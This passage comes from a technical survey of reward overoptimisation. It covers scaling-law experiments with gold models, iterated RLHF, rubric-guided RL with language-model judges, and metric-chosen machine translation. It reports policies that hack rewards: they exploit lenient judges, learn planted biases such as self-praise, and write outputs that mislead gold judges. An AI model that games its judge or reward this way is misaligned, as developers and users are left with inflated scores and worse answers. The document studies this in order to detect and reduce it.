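where p is the share of all outputs that are possible answers to a given prompt. It stands in, rather crudely, for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The practical advice is that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more units.

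Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70B gold model and reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from the Qwen3 family. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the 0.6B models, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger reward models, at least when the labels were free of noise.

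This supports the finding that more comparisons raise the peak, and adds that the returns shrink quickly. It is weaker evidence about the fall after the peak, because the fits use only the highest point of each curve. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policy. As a substitute for reinforcement learning, they reweighted the same 8,192 answers, and they leave actual training and human preferences to future work.

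Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested the best-of-n law without a gold model. They used 14 public reward models on school mathematics problems, where correctness can serve as the measure of real quality, and report that the law's parabola fits well up to n = 1,024.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, DPO and related methods also degrade at higher KL divergence. Size does seem to help in this setting, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a result in which a 6.9B model drifted less than a 1B model.

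### Refreshing the reward model

Since a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, developers can stop at intervals, collect comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same in every round. The total is then

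$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

Refreshing therefore adds βd ln k to the final gold score, or 1.39βd for four rounds. The α term doesn't change, so refreshing doesn't reduce the steady shortfall caused by random noise in the score.

The formula overstates the gain from adding rounds. It puts the peak k times further out and makes it k times as high, because it assumes that every new round gains as much as the first. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the rounds become short enough, and they left its assumptions for others to check.

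In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7B gold model, a 410M policy and reward models of 70M and 160M parameters. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labelled pairs and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Drift shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. For most methods, however, the gains faded after three rounds, so it looks wrong to assume that every round helps equally, at least for models this small. Every variant they tried still showed some drift after four rounds.

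Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all previous and current rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was the safe choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from drift that had already occurred. The results from Wolf and colleagues are therefore a reason to refresh the reward model early, before the policy has learned to exploit the first one.

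### What a simulated judge cannot show

The gold model is itself an automated score, with errors of its own. If it scores some kind of answer too high, the smaller reward models learn the same error from its labels. Both scores then rise together, and the result looks like an improvement. In the riddle, for example, the gold model rated the pothole answer at 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 looks like a recovery on that question only because of this error.

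Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by different reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. The risk is clear in their experiments because the gold model, the reward models and the policy all belong to the GPT-3 family. They measured only the drift that comes from learning the gold model imperfectly. A reward model trained on human comparisons would copy the raters' mistakes, and gold scores cannot be used to measure how much those mistakes matter.

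Simulated labels are also more consistent than human ones. The gold model in the original design always picks the answer it scores higher, whereas people contradict themselves and each other. Aouad and colleagues tested whether this matters by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 34% of them. The relationship between data and peak quality still held, with a slightly looser fit. Random inconsistency therefore seems manageable, but a bias that people share doesn't average out in the same way.

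The design also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that copied those raters perfectly would have given it a high score. For these reasons, the general shape of the simulated curves is probably more trustworthy than the exact point where they peak. A developer who used such a curve to choose a safe KL divergence would be assuming that the gold model's scores stay reliable up to that point.

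### Does agreement before training predict the result?

Running a full optimisation for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model picks the preferred answer. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, but called their evidence weak. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) later observed in *RewardBench 2* that better tests of reward models have not brought matching gains in the tasks people use the models for.

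In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models from the same 8B language model by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each model served in turn as the gold model, or simulated judge, with the other nine as scores, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold-score gain from optimising the imperfect score by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. They then compared this fraction with the imperfect score's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

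Spearman's rho between reward model accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Measuring accuracy and the result on the same subject didn't guarantee a good prediction either. Under reinforcement learning, rho was only 0.15 when both were measured on mathematics prompts.

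If random noise were the only problem, accuracy would settle the matter. With normally distributed quality and independent normal error, accuracy depends only on the correlation ρ between score and quality:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Wen and colleagues solve an equivalent equation numerically. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, so by the slope formula of the previous section quality rises half as fast as the score. At 90% accuracy it rises 90% as fast. Their measurements included clear exceptions. Quality barely fell as n grew when one reward model was the gold standard, but with another it fell for nearly all the scores, including some with similar accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary answers can't be used to tell harmless noise from the errors that cause a collapse.

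Wen and colleagues got slightly better forecasts by testing on five answers per prompt instead of two. For reinforcement learning, rho between the test and the result rose from 0.64 to about 0.68. Measuring agreement within each group of five by accuracy, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau made little difference. All their reward models came from one base model and differed only in label noise, so they were probably more alike than the reward models a developer would choose between.

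### Building a better test

Kim and colleagues used a more varied set of reward models and asked which kind of test best predicts drift. They fitted the best-of-n law to real quality and to the reward model's score, and defined the degree of drift, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the quality curve. γ therefore counts any gap between the curves, even if quality never falls. Measuring γ for one reward model took over 500,000 generated answers, so they looked for a test that could predict it with less computation.

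They compared 16 test designs, all of which check whether a reward model scores correct solutions above wrong ones. The table shows five of them for one of the two policies, with quality measured by correctness. The last column is r², the share of the variation in γ that the test accounts for.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
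| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | 0.41 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, fails largely because a reward model can tell the human solutions from the GPT-4 answers without doing any mathematics. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 407 for GPT-4o's rewritten versions, and the GPT-4 answers were also long. A reward model can therefore do well or badly on such a test because it favours shorter or longer answers. The best designs removed such clues and drew their mistakes from many models, since optimisation is also likely to produce varied mistakes.

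The close fit may be partly because the tests and γ use the same 500 problems. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 against γ but only 0.74 against the results of reinforcement learning, while another design exceeded 0.83 against those results. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, since γ comes from best-of-n and reinforcement learning makes different demands on a reward model. That is plausible, but the reinforcement-learning comparison used at most ten reward models, too few to conclude much from the difference between 0.74 and 0.83.

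### A test against human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the trained models, which simulated studies cannot do. They first measured how well reward models' scores matched 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models. Then they used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers, and they used DPO to train the copy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to another chosen at random. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

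The table sorts the nine reward models, each by the Arena score of the copy trained with it. Both agreement measures come from the harder prompts. Accuracy is measured on individual pairs of answers, while Spearman's rho compares the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models with the human voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Spearman's rho | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
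| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

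The untrained Llama model scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no improvement that voters could detect. Training with the best one added 38 points, which means the resulting model would be expected to win about 55% of votes against the untrained model.

Across the nine rows, the Pearson correlation with the Arena score is 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for Spearman's rho. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as people did, but it had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, and the model trained with it ended up slightly below the starting point. Averaging over thousands of answers hides a reward model's mistakes on individual ones, but training acts on individual answers. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the same project, Frick and colleagues accordingly suggest using accuracy to choose a training target and Spearman's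 rho to choose a judge for ranking finished models.

Rank correlation can still be useful for detecting drift. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Spearman's rho did as well as accuracy when computed across several answers to the same prompt. The ranking that failed in the Arena experiment was of whole systems, so the level at which a developer computes the correlation seems to matter more than which coefficient they use.

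Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the human verdicts. With nine models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also found this correlation after comparing many measures over many kinds of prompt, which tends to inflate the highest result. Giving weight to a reward model's weakest categories improved the forecasts somewhat, with correlations up to 0.80. They explain this improvement by arguing that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, which fits the theory well but rests on the same nine models. Among these models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results.

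The human choices are also biased. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name favours the longer answer, agreed with voters on 59.8% of the harder pairs, beating three of the nine reward models. On questions with a checkable answer, it picked the correct response only 46% of the time. Scoring reward models by their agreement with human votes therefore rewards some of the same habits that a drifting policy learns.

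The experiment also optimized only weakly against the reward models. DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the policy could not search for new outputs that a reward model overrates. In a separate test with programming problems, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models chose worse code as the number of candidates grew towards 32. Measures based on these curves predicted the Arena results less well than plain accuracy did, but the researchers suggest they may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of drift, such as reinforcement learning.

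## Training experiments with language-model judges and rubrics

The gold-model experiments mostly used reward models, which return a single number without explanation. For open-ended questions in medicine or science, many developers now train against a language-model judge with a rubric. People can read and correct a rubric, but experiments from 2026 show that a policy can still drift through the judge's mistakes or through what the rubric leaves out.

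### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each training prompt usually has its own criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several sources for them. Some projects apply fixed principles to every prompt, others have a language model write criteria for each one, and a few revise the criteria during training. Experts can also write them, at a higher cost. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations.

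The judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). A criterion with a positive weight w describes something the answer should do, and one with a negative weight describes a fault. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever and the rubric has three criteria.

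| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names stiff neck and trouble breathing as danger signs | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +1 | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 | Not met | 2 |

The reward is 4/5, or 0.8. An empty answer would get 0.4, because it avoids recommending aspirin. If the answer vaguely advises asking for help and the judge wrongly accepts this for the doctor criterion, the reward rises to 1.0. If the answer also claims that antibiotics cure viral fevers, that doesn't change the reward, even with a perfect judge, because none of the rubric's three criteria covers the claim.

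The experiments below all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm reinforces each answer according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. When the judge wrongly credits a criterion, the error therefore affects training if it raises the rewards of some answers in the group more than others.

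### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes four training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak, cheap judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

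To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They called a criterion newly credited if the training judge accepted it at one checkpoint but had not accepted it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject, with each criterion counted by its weight:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

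Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative, provided the panel is right, because the rule requires all three models to reject a credit.

The high starting values are not evidence of drift by themselves. A language model words its answers differently each time, so some criteria move from rejected to credited by chance, and many of these changes will be a lenient judge's mistakes. The rise from those values is more informative, though it could come from more false credits or from fewer genuine gains. Genuine gains did become scarce in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward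 continued to rise.

Larger policies showed the same pattern. When trained with the weak judge on medical questions, the 14B and 32B versions of the model also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. They reached higher panel rewards than the 7B model, so the larger models gave better answers but were no less likely to exploit the judge.

HealthBench provided a check with different questions, rubrics and grader (GPT-4.1). The run with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its listed scores give 19%. The run with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was at 0.316 at step 450. Training with even the weak judge therefore improved the model on this benchmark, and the harm came from training too long. The self-internalisation gap, an indicator computed from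 the policy's own probabilities, also levelled off or reversed midway through the weak-judge runs.

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They sorted the cases by the reason for the mistake:

- In 36.0%, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In the fever example, it might give full credit to an answer that mentions a stiff neck but not trouble breathing.
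- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, such as a recommendation without the reason that the criterion asked for.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim.

The first kind of mistake happened even though every judge's grading prompt included an instruction to give credit only if the answer met all parts of a criterion, except where the parts were just examples.

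The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 explained every case and a smaller version of it sorted them, which may have made the two judges' errors look more alike than they are.

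### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge reduced exploitation. To test whether its policy also wrote better answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model from the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models compared the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, they rated each answer on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and then gave an overall score.

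Both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote on 432 prompts:

| | Without rubric: original model wins | Without rubric: trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| With rubric: original model wins | 51 | 8 |
| With rubric: trained model wins | 304 | 69 |

The judges preferred the trained model on 373 of the 432 prompts (86%) with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 (82%) without it. The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4% for these figures. Removing the rubric reversed the verdict in favour of the original model on 304 prompts, about 70%.

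The ratings help explain why. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall score dropped from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics rewarded this kind of growth. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and 8.6% to avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for required content but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding faults. This is a correlation, since they did not train a second model on rubrics with a different balance.

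The prompt for the comparison without a rubric probably contributed to the reversal. It included instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. With a different prompt, the judges might have favoured the trained model more often. The result was milder on HealthBench questions, where the same trained model's answers grew less. The overall score there fell by only 0.24 points, and the verdict reversed in favour of the original model on 33% of the prompts with clear winners.

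All four trained models still lost to the original model when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric. Training with the strong judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science, but that judge couldn't penalise faults the rubric didn't cover.

A developer can separate judge errors from rubric omissions by changing one part of the grading at a time. Replacing the judge while keeping the rubric exposes judge errors, and removing the rubric while keeping the judges can expose omissions. Some cases don't fit clearly into either category, as examples in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show. In one, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the capital gives full marks. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what a correct one must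 include, so a wrong definition passes, though a more knowledgeable judge might catch it.

*Rubric Armor* tries to repair such gaps before training. One model writes answers that meet every criterion but contain a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch them. On pairs of answers from nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly. The method can only catch defects that its models can detect, so it would miss errors that the models share.

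### Planting a known bias in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had to discover the judges' mistakes after the fact. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a mistake on purpose, so they knew what to look for. One judge scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, which gives the clean score. A second judge looks only for a planted feature and sets b to 1 if the answer has it and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the sum:

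$$\text{training reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The planted features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself and a fixed three-part layout. Wang and colleagues tried each feature on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, for eight runs in all. The clean score contains no planted bonus, but it may still reflect the first judge's own biases. As a check, two authors graded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

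Drift is considered to have started when the average gap between the training reward and the clean score reaches a threshold and the planted feature appears in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues tried three thresholds for the gap and four for the share. For each of the 12 combinations, they found the first step at which both conditions held, and they took the most common of these steps as the onset. The range from the earliest to the latest step shows how much the estimated onset depends on the choice of thresholds.

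Every answer with the planted feature earns exactly 0.5 extra, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers have it. Neither condition requires the clean score to fall, so the onset marks when the policy has begun to exploit the bias regularly. Quality may start to decline at a different time.

| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
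| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Three-part layout | None | – | – |
| Instructions | Warm closing | None | – | – |

The proposed explanation for the differences in timing is the odds ratio, which compares how common the feature is among good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any drift. If half of the good answers have the feature, the odds are 1 to 1. If two-thirds of the bad answers have it, the odds are 2 to 1, and the odds ratio is 0.5. A low ratio means that ordinary training on the task tends to suppress the feature, so the policy takes longer to learn to use it to get the bonus. Ordinary training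 does not tend to suppress a feature that is at least as common in good answers as in bad ones.

The data fit this explanation fairly well. Spearman's rho between the odds ratio and the onset is −0.83 across the six runs, and within each task a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. But there are only six runs, and the odds ratio depends on the period over which it is measured. For the three-part layout on instruction tasks, it is 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The onset also depends on the size of the bonus. For particular words on health questions, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

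Once the policy had found a bias, the feature usually spread quickly. The three-part layout was the exception, apparently because the small model had difficulty producing it. When asked directly, the model produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%.

The two runs without drift show that a policy doesn't always find a flaw in the judge, even when the judge gives a large bonus for exploiting it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to discover in the available time, and that longer training might have changed the result. A training run without drift is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no exploitable bias.

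Models that learned to exploit a bias did worse on related benchmarks. Training with the clean score alone raised the model's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4. The result rose only to 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with the bonus for a warm closing, and it fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. On instruction tasks, all three runs that drifted ended below the starting score. Results on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, often barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could have missed the damage. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of exploitation without access to the clean score.

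### Rubric Dropout

A policy can exploit a fixed criterion at every step of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this harder by randomly removing part of each rubric, usually 30% or 50% of its criteria, whenever they compute a training reward. They keep at least three criteria and draw a new selection at every step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same selection, because GRPO compares those answers with one another.

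Dropout doesn't make a trick less profitable on average relative to honest improvement. Suppose criterion k puts an answer a_k points ahead of its group's average. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k a_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

If f = 0.5 and two answers are each 10 points ahead under the full rubric, both have an average lead of 5. The standard deviation is 5 for an answer whose whole lead comes from one criterion, and 1.6 for an answer that gains 1 point from each of ten. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they treat the idea as intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

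In one study, Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a gold judge to measure drift on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the gold score of the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, after drift had begun.

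| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical gain is doubtful because a second run of the 4B model with 50% dropout averaged 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. Nearly all the other settings were run only once. The science gains for the 8B model are more convincing because both dropout rates gave an improvement about twice the difference between the two 4B medical runs with 50% dropout.

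Even there, dropout slowed the drift without stopping it. The gold score of the 8B science model fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without. Dropout changed peak scores much less than late ones, and in this case the peak rose from 67.5 to 69.8. A developer who could afford a gold judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak than by adding dropout and training to the end. Dropout is most useful when nobody knows where the peak is. It adds almost no overhead, but too much can hurt, as in the medical 8B runs, where 60% dropout lowered the average by 0.5 points.

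Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria state a requirement and each is dropped with probability 0.5, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops all the criteria in a group together. Its gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than that of ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the medical 4B model, and ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the earlier pair of runs in that setting.

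Neither version can add a criterion that nobody wrote. The gold judge also graded with rubrics, so these experiments do not show whether judges without a rubric would still prefer the original model.

### What a panel of models can establish without people

A reference model is most informative when its score and the training judge's score move in opposite directions. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the reference model would shift its whole curve by a constant, which can't make the curve fall while the training score rises. The declines under weak judges are therefore hard to explain by a difference in strictness alone. But this argument fails if the reference model's errors grow as the policy changes.

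Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts on individual criteria in each subject. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which balances false credits against missed ones and reaches 100 for a perfect match. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of that judge's new credits, and some of those rejections may have been the panel's errors.

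The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, only four to six points below the strong one, but its exploitation rates were far higher. As in the reward-model experiments, a modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers went with a large difference under optimisation. The experts' verdicts also can't show how accurate the panel was on answers optimised to satisfy a judge, because the experts had graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

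Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. If the average correlation between two models' errors is φ, then k models carry as much information as this many independent ones:

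$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were correct 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. Grading with a rubric is a different task, but if errors were equally correlated in that task, a panel of three models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

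Training can also produce outputs that mislead the reference model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Mahmoud experiments, as their gold judge. When smaller judges scored answers directly, the gold score rose and then fell as usual, even when those judges were given rubrics from the gold judge. When small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose very high, but the policy had learned to produce outputs that misled both the gold judge and the model that grades Arena-Hard. A developer who didn't read the outputs would have thought the training had succeeded.

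A panel can show that a training judge is giving credit for things that stronger models reject, and it can do so at many more checkpoints than people could grade. High scores from the panel are weaker evidence, since the models may share a blind spot or the policy may have learned to produce answers that mislead all of them. In the medical experiment, the same three models preferred the trained policy when they used a rubric and the original policy when they did not. Doctors and patients would have to rate those answers to show which result was closer to real quality.

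## Translations chosen by a metric and marked by human raters

In machine translation, researchers have several times let a metric pick the translations and then asked people whether the picks were any better.

### Choosing among candidates

An ordinary translation system produces one translation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word, or piece of a word, at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations going and returns the most probable complete one it finds. A system that selects by metric instead draws many candidates at random and uses a metric to choose one.

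The simpler method is reranking, which is best-of-n with a reference-free metric as the score. Such a metric needs only the source text and the candidate.

Other metrics need a human reference translation to compare with, and for new text there isn't one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates as stand-ins. If u(yᵢ, yⱼ) is the metric's score for candidate yᵢ when yⱼ serves as the reference, MBR decoding picks the candidate with the highest average:

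$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose the source sentence says that a shop closes at six, and the system generates three candidates: "The shop closes at six" (A), "The shop shuts at six" (B) and "The shop closes at five" (C). All the scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average | Reference-free score |
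|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.80 | – | 0.78 | 0.790 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.78 | – | 0.865 | 0.85 |

MBR decoding picks A, while reranking picks C, which gives the wrong time. Under MBR decoding, C scores only 0.01 below A because this metric penalizes a different verb more than a different number. MBR decoding also takes far more computation. With 128 candidates, it needs 16,256 comparisons, while reranking needs 128 scores.

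### Warnings from 2022

A real metric had much the same weakness. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, trained systems to translate between German and English, drew 100 candidate translations per sentence, and used COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, to choose among them. In one German sentence, a musician left a band in 1970. The translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980, while the one chosen with chrF++, a formula that counts shared words and character sequences, had the right year.

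A manual check confirmed the pattern. About 4.4% of numbers were wrong in translations chosen with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, compared with 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The translations chosen with COMET also had more errors in names.

An earlier test at the 2021 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's yearly evaluation, had not exposed this fault, because COMET mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The size of the penalty also matters, because real candidates usually differ in several ways. Amrhein and Sennrich found that altering a number lowered a candidate's score by 0.037 on average, while similar changes to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore win on slightly better wording elsewhere. Retraining COMET on about 61,000 examples with planted mistakes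 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Ordinary beam search made fewer such mistakes than any of the selection methods, so the weakness was easier to overlook in beam search output.

While Amrhein and Sennrich counted specific errors, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues asked people to rate whole translations from 1 to 5 in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). One method reranked up to 200 candidates with COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET. Another, the tuned reranker, combined four reference-free metrics with the translation system's probabilities, using weights chosen to raise the COMET score.

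| Test | COMET, beam search | COMET, COMET-QE reranker | People, beam search | People, COMET-QE reranker | People, tuned reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
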